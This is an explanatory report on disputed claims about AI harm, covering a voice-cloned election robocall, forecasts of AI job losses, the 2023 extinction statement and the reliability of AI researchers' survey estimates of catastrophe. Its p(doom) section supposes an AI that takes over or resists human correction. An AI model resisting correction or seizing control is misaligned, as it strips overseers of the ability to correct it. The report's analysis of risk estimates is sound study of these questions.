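# Is the debate about AI harm weaponised? Expert estimates, disputed claims and public uncertainty

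## What is being argued about, and what would count as weaponising it?

The debate about AI harm concerns what damage artificial intelligence (AI) has done, is doing and may yet do. It involves AI researchers, heads of AI companies, economists, philosophers, politicians and campaigners. Some of them believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Others find that far-fetched, and worry more about the people AI already hurts, or that fear would hold back useful technology. Each side also accuses the other of choosing its claims for profit or power.

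A harm claim is a statement that AI has caused, is causing or will cause some particular damage, or a denial of such a statement. Someone who says AI will eliminate no jobs is making a harm claim and needs to support it with evidence, just as someone who predicts job losses does.

### Claims about the record, the future and catastrophe

Some claims about AI harm concern documented events. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and a street magician made the recording for $150 with voice-cloning software. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a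 calling firm placed 9,581 of the calls by 7:12 that evening, and all of them displayed the phone number of a former state party chair who knew nothing about them.

Emails, call logs and payment records support nearly every detail of the episode, but people still disagree about what it amounts to. A jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025). Five months later, a federal court entered a default judgment against him on all four claims in a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and other plaintiffs, which he had never appeared to defend. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he would not pay the fine or the $22,500 the court had awarded to three voters. The evidence that someone used AI to mislead voters is strong. We can't tell from the number of calls how many people stayed at home, so a claim that AI changed the vote would need a different kind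 of evidence.

Forecasts are harder to check. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, so the evidence so far is only partial. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, had found no significant effect on the US labour market by July 2026. McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's model, with workers whose jobs contain few, and found that unemployment had not worsened in the first group relative to the second.

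By November new claims for unemployment benefit were averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives two readings of such figures. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect about one more calm year before AI displaces workers in larger numbers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI is a "normal technology" that shifts the tasks within a job towards checking and supervising more than it abolishes the job. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) raises the possibility that the effect is appearing as slower hiring, which layoff figures would not show.

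People tend to leave out a forecast's assumptions when they repeat it. In October 2026 Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers if it raises productivity by 15% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A year earlier, Briggs and a colleague had estimated 6–7% under the same condition, within a range of 3% to 14%. Quoting "one in 11 workers" without the condition and the range makes an estimate sound like a measurement.

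Claims about catastrophe have no record behind them, and often no date. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of human control over the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates existential risk from extinction risk, because people could survive and still permanently lose any say in what happens to them. A disaster that kills millions but leaves a civilisation able to recover is not existential in this sense. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People count different outcomes as "doom", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating the number.

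*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes the number apart into four probabilities. Call *p*₁ the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. Then *p*₂ is the chance that such an AI takes over, *p*₃ the chance that an AI which takes over has goals at odds with human ones, and *p*₄ the chance that an AI with good goals nevertheless resists correction. That gives:

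p(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

With invented values of 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the answer is about 7%. If a nearer date cuts the chance of transformative AI arriving in time from 0.8 to 0.4, the answer falls to about 3.5%, though nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous the AI would be. A listener therefore learns rather little from a p(doom) without a time horizon.

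### From one sentence to a political fight

Until 2023 the argument about AI catastrophe stayed mostly among specialists. That spring the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI training. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the danger of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not. About a month later the journal *Nature* responded with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when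 AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who attacks the editorial at length in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), quotes its main charges that stories about existential risk are fearmongering and that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

Politicians listened to the warning at first. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace it in a September 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, and in SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing and liability that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. At the Paris AI summit of 2025, governments moved away from existential risk, a shift that Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomes "for the time being". By September 2026 the disagreement had become an open political fight.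 Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Amodei's warning that AI might wipe out humanity with the view of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called it nonsense.

### Four questions that people run together

The Center's sentence makes a claim about how much priority the risk deserves, and it contains no probability or date. A person could sign it while putting the chance of extinction at 2% or at 50%, and expecting the danger in five years or in eighty. Priority is one of four things a harm claim can be about, along with how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and how soon it could come. People in the debate often switch between the four, and much of what looks like disagreement about likelihood is actually about one of the other three.

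*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), a reply published on the same day as the Center's statement, is a clear example. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan grant that recent advances may have raised the probability of a rogue AI killing everyone, and they don't deny that this would be terrible. But they suspect that most signatories think runaway AI is some way off and needs a scientific advance that nobody can yet foresee. If the signatories really feared the next generation of systems, they argue, the company heads among them ought to shut down their data centres at once. They conclude that present risks should take priority, because runaway AI is a distant danger and AI already does harm. Someone could agree with that conclusion while accepting every probability the signatories might offer.

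Price judges priority by severity, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. He takes a rough limit from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He would treat that as the upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a 2023 post in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic, put his p(doom) below 1%. That is a dismissive answer to the question of how likely disaster is, but even a risk of 0.1% would be 10,000 times Price's limit.

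The bar itself is questionable because a rate per flight and a one-time probability are different quantities. There is also an old objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that if a big enough disaster outweighs any improbability, anyone can forbid anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the estimates in dispute. Bareis and colleagues argue that risk assessors usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability, but here the loss is nearly boundless and the probability is speculative. In 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, they found many bold claims with little support. The severity of a danger can justify studying it closely, but it doesn't show how probable the danger is.

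Reducing AI's present harms and preventing extinction don't have to be competing priorities. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on present problems could also help prevent extinction, and the Center's press release included a call for action on harms that people already feel. But money and attention are limited, so people still have to decide what comes first.

### Who counts as an expert, and why honest people go wrong

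The Center sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Amodei is in the first group. The second includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The press release has a headline about "Top AI Scientists" and counts Hellman among its three Turing Award winners. Nothing here is dishonest, but someone who read only the headline would not guess that the list also includes a congressman and a former UN disarmament official.

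Price advises listening to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are". In his main example, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, that was easy, because the engineers who warned about the booster seals had designed them. This is harder with AI, because nobody has yet built the system that the catastrophe warnings are about. It is therefore useful to ask what each "expert" is expert in. Someone who trains language models for a living may have no special skill at forecasting, and probably knows less about hiring than a labour economist does. Credentials don't settle who to listen to either, since Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds prominent AI scientists, including LeCun and Hinton, spread from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic.

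Anyone, including experts, can engage in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion they already want, often without noticing. An investor in AI may find every safety study thin, and someone who has spent a decade warning about AI may find every reassuring dataset premature. Price considers it a danger sign if you catch yourself thinking less of the messenger because you dislike the message.

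Information overload is a different problem, in which claims arrive faster than a person can check or weigh them. Someone who followed the jobs story only in *Fortune* would have read in July 2026 that AI had no significant effect on employment, in October that it might displace one worker in 11, and in November that the layoffs had not happened yet but were coming. All three can be true at once, but working that out takes more time than most readers have.

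### What would make a harm claim a weapon

This report defines a weaponised claim as a claim about AI harm that someone chooses or reshapes for its effect on an opponent, a rule or a market, beyond what its evidence supports. The definition requires both the purpose and the overstatement, because everyone who speaks in public wants to have some effect, and plenty of people overstate things by accident. Nobody can see a purpose directly, so the definition is useful only together with four signs that an outsider can observe.

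One sign of weaponising is a claim that goes beyond its source and that the speaker keeps making after being corrected. The Center's statement asked for priority "alongside" nuclear war, while the headline of its own press release put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size. The headline does stretch the statement, but it would show this sign only if the Center kept making the claim after someone pointed out the gap.

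One sign of weaponising would be a claim that changes to suit the speaker's advantage. Lichtenberg reports that in May 2025 Amodei warned of mass job losses, in May 2026 he gave a milder picture in which people do ten times as much with the tasks left to them, and in June he returned to warning of lasting job loss. These shifts alone prove little, because people also revise their views as data come in. They would have to match something Amodei stood to gain, such as a sale or a vote on a bill, and Lichtenberg's account shows no such match. McCrory's public dissent also makes a single company line seem less likely, though a company can benefit from expressing two views.

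One sign of weaponising is that critics attack the speaker instead of the claim. *Nature*'s editors likened the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand", and Price complains that they had no comparable body of expertise behind their dismissal. Lazar and colleagues also bring up interests, writing that the industry leaders who signed had proposed rules that would entrench their own power. But most of their article deals with whether the claim is right, and questioning motives in addition to arguing the substance doesn't count as this sign.

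Hiding payment or coordination would count as weaponising the debate. The robocall is an odd case. Kramer testified that he had meant it as a wake-up call about the dangers of AI, "my one good deed this year". If that is true, it was an argument for regulating AI, and he delivered it under another person's phone number to thousands of people who could not know who was behind it. The FCC disagreed, finding that he intended to defraud and cause harm.

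A single sign is weak evidence. The signs also cannot distinguish a cynic from a sincere believer engaged in motivated reasoning, since both may keep repeating a figure after its source has disowned it. They can support a judgement about a claim and how people use it, but only a much less certain one about anyone's character.

Open advocacy looks different. The Center openly sought to influence governments. It put its own name on the statement, listed the signatories and confirmed their signatures by email or in person. A trade body that lobbies against AI rules in its own name, with figures that others can check, is also engaged in open advocacy. Honest disagreement can be just as heated. Goldman's economists and Narayanan look at the same low level of layoffs and expect different futures, and their predictions are specific enough for the next recession to count as evidence against one of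 them.

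## What have surveys of AI experts found?

A recession may one day settle part of the argument about AI and jobs. No survivable event would settle the argument about extinction in the same way, so people who argue about catastrophe rely on what AI experts believe. They mostly cite two surveys. In one, thousands of AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad, and the median answer was 5%. In the other, thousands of AI researchers named the one thing about AI that worried them most, and about 3% named existential risk. People can quote the 5% to alarm an audience or the 3% to calm it.

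### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run this survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with most of the questions unchanged. The team defines experts as people who have recently published in leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it invited only researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's biggest conferences, and received 352 and 738 responses respectively. For 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people took part, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

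About 20,000 people received an invitation that year, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One of them, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's point of view. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, puts the response rate at about 15%. She and her colleagues also acknowledge that the people on their list are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

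Much of the questionnaire is about dates, including when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. This 13-year shift is large, given that the date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

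Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same event, and the answer was 2116. This looks like a very large framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. But respondents may have understood the two questions differently. Some may have thought of occupations as including physical work, or pictured employers actually adopting the machines, when the question was only about what would be feasible.

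Respondents answered the most quoted question by typing in a number, with no curve involved. It asked how likely "future AI advances" were to bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That outcome is close to the definition of existential risk, and the question sets no deadline.

The team gave two other versions to other random groups. One replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the other added a limit of 100 years to the original sentence.

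| Version of the question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could bring about such an outcome, so the estimate for it should be no higher than the estimate for all the ways together. Yet the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for all the ways together. A few words in the question can produce a difference of that size, so it is not reliable evidence about the actual risk.

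The mean is higher than the median because a worried minority of the researchers gave high estimates. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the top row of the table. Most of that group think catastrophe is improbable, but the two highest answers pull up the mean. Quoting only the median would hide how worried the minority are, but the mean gives their answers a lot of weight.

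### Optimists who also expect a real chance of disaster

For another question in the survey, respondents imagine that machines have reached this better-than-human level and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of the latter. The median share for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2016 and 2022.

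In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimistic overall but saw at least that much risk. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

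So the sample does not divide into people who fear AI and people who like it. Depending on the questions asked, a journalist could interview one of these optimists and accurately report either a cheerful story or a frightening one.

More than half of the respondents said that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of six scenarios besides extinction, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should get higher priority.

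AI Impacts published the 2024 wave of its survey in September 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the main results in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Of the 1,580 researchers who answered, most were academics with no company affiliation, and 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

Alexander's "over half" for 2024 may not be a rise from 2023, because the answers depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across versions of the question. The 51.4% must come from a version with a median of at least 10%, which points to the one about losing control. If the 2024 figure comes from the same version, researchers answered much as they had a year before. If it comes from the plain version, which had a median of 5% in 2023,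 the median at least doubled. It is fair to describe the 2024 result as "over half of researchers", but "rising alarm among researchers" is a guess until someone matches the figure to its wording.

### The one thing that worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) set out to avoid probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. In their RAI UK summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the answers are useful for showing how researchers perceive risk now, not as predictions.

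They also used a much wider definition of an expert, counting everyone who had posted work in any of four AI-related subject areas of an online archive of research papers between January 2020 and February 2024. This group of about 165,000 people included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Among those whose answers they analysed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 71% had a PhD. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The survey was available only in English.

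The UCL survey's published response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started it. Of these, 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. The 4.3% figure is the one to compare with the 2023 Expert Survey's 15%, as Grace does. The UCL team analysed responses from about 1,500 more people than the Expert Survey did, but invited about five times as many.

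Respondents could choose from lists of risks and benefits, but the result that travelled came from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It drew 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them by hand into provisional categories, the team argued these over and revised them, and they then sorted the rest into 51 categories. An answer could go into as many as three. These are the largest, with two further down that matter for the argument about catastrophe:

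| Category | Share of answers | What people wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Criminals, armies or companies using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Wrong or unsuitable use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Unemployment and replacement of workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Laypeople misjudging what AI is |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Polarisation, changed relationships and norms |
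| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated promises |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair or discriminatory results |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI, human extinction |

No single concern came close to a majority of respondents. Existential risk ranked 16th, behind hype, at 3.4%, or about 130 people. One respondent, whose answer was classed under malicious use, did not fear a computer like HAL 9000, the murderous one in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but worried about people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit.

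The size of the existential share depends partly on how the coders defined their categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category. So was "disempowerment", at 1.0%, although one respondent in it described humans gradually losing out as AI systems become more capable and general, which the Expert Survey would have counted as a catastrophe if it were severe and permanent. "Advanced AI" had 2.0% and "safety" 1.6%, and in the sample answer for "safety" a respondent warned that human-level AI is coming before anyone is ready for it. The five categories add up to 12%, but that overstates the share of people whose main worry was an AI catastrophe, because some answers are in more than one category and many people who worry about alignment are thinking of something less than the end of the world. The share is probably between 3% and 12%, and even at 12% the great majority would be most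 worried about something else.

Researchers' main worries about AI varied with what they expected of it. The UCL team asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, is inevitable, but did not define the term. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% and 10% respectively. It makes sense that people who doubt AGI will ever exist would worry more about hype. More surprisingly, those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

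Researchers in companies were more likely than other respondents to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) as concerns. Hardly any of them mentioned the environment. It would be odd for company researchers to complain about hype if they had been trained to talk up their products.

The survey also had a reassuring result, with 87% of respondents saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks and only 9% saying that the risks are greater. The 87% includes people who thought the benefits and risks were balanced, so it would be wrong to report that 87% of AI researchers say the benefits outweigh the risks.

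### Other samples, and the same ambivalence

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard also found a mixture of hope and fear. For a 2025 paper, they surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, whom they found through the contact authors listed on journal articles. About 8% of those they approached replied. The researchers then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers without fixing the groups beforehand. According to O’Donovan and colleagues’ summary of the results, the largest group (40.9%) was ambivalent, meaning that its members saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% fell into a group that Bao and colleagues call ambiguous, while 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical and 0.2% were indifferent.

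That finding can be compared with the Expert Survey's optimists who allowed a 5% chance of disaster. The two teams contacted researchers from different lists and asked different questions, and only one asked for a probability. Yet both found that a large share of researchers expect great good from AI and take its dangers seriously. Agreement between two such different surveys is somewhat better evidence of what a profession thinks than a single survey with a low response rate, which is weak evidence. However, people with no strong feelings about AI may have ignored both invitations.

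Survey results can depend heavily on the choice of question, even when the question doesn't mention catastrophe. In a smaller poll, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, surveyed 475 of its members, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with the UCL finding that 51% of researchers thought AGI inevitable, because a researcher can believe both that AGI is bound to come and that it will take a new idea. The poll also found that 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI.

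### Why a 5% median and a 3% share do not conflict

People can take a risk seriously even if it isn't their main worry. Many homeowners, for example, would say there is a small but serious chance that their house will ever burn down, and they pay for insurance every year because of it. Yet nearly all would name the mortgage or the roof as their biggest worry about owning the house.

The same thing can happen with AI researchers. If 100 researchers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% but were more troubled by the misinformation they see every day, the Expert Survey would report a median of 5%, and the UCL survey would report that existential risk was nobody's main worry. If 97 of them instead thought catastrophe impossible and three thought it almost certain, the median would be zero and the UCL figure would be 3%. The two figures can vary almost independently because the first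 is a probability and the second is the share of researchers whose main worry is existential risk.

Of the four things a harm claim can be about, the Expert Survey asks only about likelihood. The UCL question is closer to asking about priority, and it lets respondents decide how much likelihood, severity and nearness should matter. Severity evidently did not decide the answer for most of them. If they had weighed risks by the size of the loss, as Price would, even a 5% chance of extinction would have come first. Few respondents put it first, which suggests that most researchers think the chance is well below 5%, think the danger is far off, or don't rank their concerns by multiplying likelihood by severity. The data cannot show which of these explanations is right.

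Neither figure supports the broader conclusions that people in the debate want to draw from it. RAI UK's summary, whose title continues "Our survey suggests not", goes too far. The question allowed only one answer, so people who named jobs or misinformation as their chief worry may also be quite concerned about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues also call the low share a corrective to the "AI safety" focus on speculative, long-term risks. It is a corrective about what researchers put first, but it gives no reason to lower anyone's estimate of how likely those risks are. Similarly, a 5% median is not evidence that researchers want extinction at the top of the political agenda, or that they worry about it a great deal.

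Part of the difference may also come from who answered, since researchers who publish at the top machine-learning conferences are a narrower group than everyone who has posted an AI-related paper. The best test would put both questions to the same people, and the Expert Survey comes fairly close. Its respondents gave the 5% median, and more than half of them also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial concern, so they shared many of the worries found in the other survey.

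### What has changed since 2024

All of these large surveys are old for this field. The researchers in the UCL survey answered in the summer of 2024, and the newest wave of the Expert Survey is from the same year, though its report came out in September 2026. None of the respondents had seen the models of 2026, which can complete long tasks that the systems of 2024 could not.

AI experts, as a group, have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated progress, and not by much. Todd says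 he also underestimated it.

Alexander thinks the Expert Survey's figures for catastrophe would probably be higher now. That is plausible but not certain, because researchers can be astonished by how fast AI improves and still think it will be controllable. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, their forecast for when machines would outperform humans moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed at about 5%.

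Newer evidence comes from smaller groups or different questions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They write that many leading researchers expect AI to have a greater impact than every earlier technological revolution, because AI will learn to do AI research and so speed up its own development. Twenty-five long interviews can help explain why researchers hold this view, but they are not a reliable guide to how many hold it, particularly when "leading" researchers may differ from the rest.

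*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had found researchers divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better. The two results suggest that opinion may have shifted, but researchers who want to slow down need not have raised their estimates of the probability of extinction. They may be worried about jobs or security, or they may still estimate the probability at 5% but now consider that too high a risk.

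The most recent figures from the Expert Survey's own question come from an event audience rather than from experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the plain 2023 version. Before the event began, the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. People who attend an event about existential risk are hardly typical. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered bands where the original had a blank, and AI had progressed for more than two years since the original survey. Because all of these things changed at once, the tenfold gap between the 2023 median and this one can't show how far opinion has moved.

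## How reliable are expert probabilities of catastrophe?

Critics of the Expert Survey's 5% median make two different complaints. Some doubt that it reflects what AI researchers believe, because the respondents may be unrepresentative or the question may have confused them. Others accept it as a record of belief, but think nobody knows enough about advanced AI to put a probability on catastrophe. Katja Grace has good answers to most complaints of the first kind, but fewer to the second, which she partly shares.

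### Who answered and who did not

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not take part. Non-response bias may therefore have skewed the results, since the people who answer a survey can hold different opinions from those who do not.

An invented example gives an idea of how large the error could be. Suppose 3,000 researchers answer, and 40% of them (1,200) put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Suppose also that researchers who think this are three times as likely to answer as the rest, so that one in three of them replies, against one in nine of the others. Then the 1,200 worried replies stand for 3,600 worried researchers, and the other 1,800 replies stand for 16,200 who are less worried. The true share is 3,600 out of 19,800, or about 18%, which is less than half of the survey's figure. In general, if a share *q* of respondents hold a view,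 and holding it makes people *k* times as likely to respond, then:

true share = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

A much smaller bias could move the median. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to answer the survey as the others, the true share would be just under half, and the median would be below 5%.

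In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace gives evidence against a large bias. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions answered none, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, about 95% reached the end. Grace reasons that if the subject of extinction put researchers off, many would have quit when they reached it, and few did.

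Her best evidence comes from people with no particular interest in the subject. When asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was also 5%, so committed worriers can't have produced the overall median.

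That check doesn't catch every kind of bias. A researcher who expects AI to become enormously powerful may be more willing to answer a survey about its future than a colleague who sees it as a set of useful tools, even if neither has thought much about the social impacts. The enthusiast would probably also give higher odds to extreme outcomes, good and bad. Grace's evidence makes a threefold difference in response rates look very unlikely, but it doesn't make a 1.4-fold difference look so. Women answered at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the population, so this can't have changed the results much. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia also answered less often, but their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was higher, which would bias the results in the opposite direction.

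Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had ignored her invitation to the survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people who get less email. She may be right, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes.

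Grace's defence also gives a reason to doubt the 5% figure. If researchers who have barely thought about the question give the same median as everyone else, the figure doesn't depend on much thought. Dietterich, who turned down an invitation to take part, doubts that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and respondents weren't asked to justify their numbers. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, so more thought doesn't seem to reduce concern. But people who find an idea alarming are also more likely to keep thinking about it, which could explain this pattern.

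### Percentages and "1 in X"

The form of the answer affects estimates as well as the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take until there was a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task. They asked the other half how likely this was within given numbers of years. The first group put the 50% date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, although both were giving the same information.

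Answers to the extinction questions look steadier. Each of the four versions, counting the one about "extremely bad" outcomes, had a median of 5% or 10%, which Grace takes as a sign that the result is robust. The means vary more. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" a mean of 9%, but when they typed a single number for extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 16.2% in the plain version. "Extremely bad" should be the wider category, so its mean should be at least as high. Perhaps seeing the good outcomes on the same page reminded respondents to assign them some probability.

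All four versions also asked for percentages, and one experiment suggests that this matters a great deal. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, and his co-workers asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Some of the graduates first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

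The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader thought the format alone might explain the lower estimates, because 0.1% feels low and 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are the same number. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" would then give very different probabilities depending on the format. Another reader had the opposite intuition and proposed a rerun with the same examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. If the estimates still fell, the examples would be responsible.

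Grace doubts that the effect undermines her survey. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. Many respondents also entered 10% or 50%. If 5% stood for a tiny number, those answers would need explaining too, since it would be odd for people to mean 10% or more when hardly anyone really believed 5%. She knew of only one case in which anyone had observed the effect. Even if it is real, she points out, nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. A list of freak accidents may correct people's sense of scale, or it may just pull their answers towards the numbers on the list.

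Those are good reasons to think that researchers who typed 5% did not mean 1 in 20 million, but weaker reasons to think that they would have said 5% in another format. Superforecasters, who have more practice with small probabilities, gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100 in a 2022 forecasting tournament, which is far below 5% but far above 1 in 20 million. Grace and colleagues themselves write that if unimportant changes in wording produce large changes in the answers, even the combined answer is not an accurate guide to the truth.

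### What would count as the catastrophe

The survey's phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers both everyone's death and futures in which billions of people survive but have no control over what happens to them. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether it included cases such as a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent, or a future in which people slowly handed decisions over to machines and most welcomed the change at the time.

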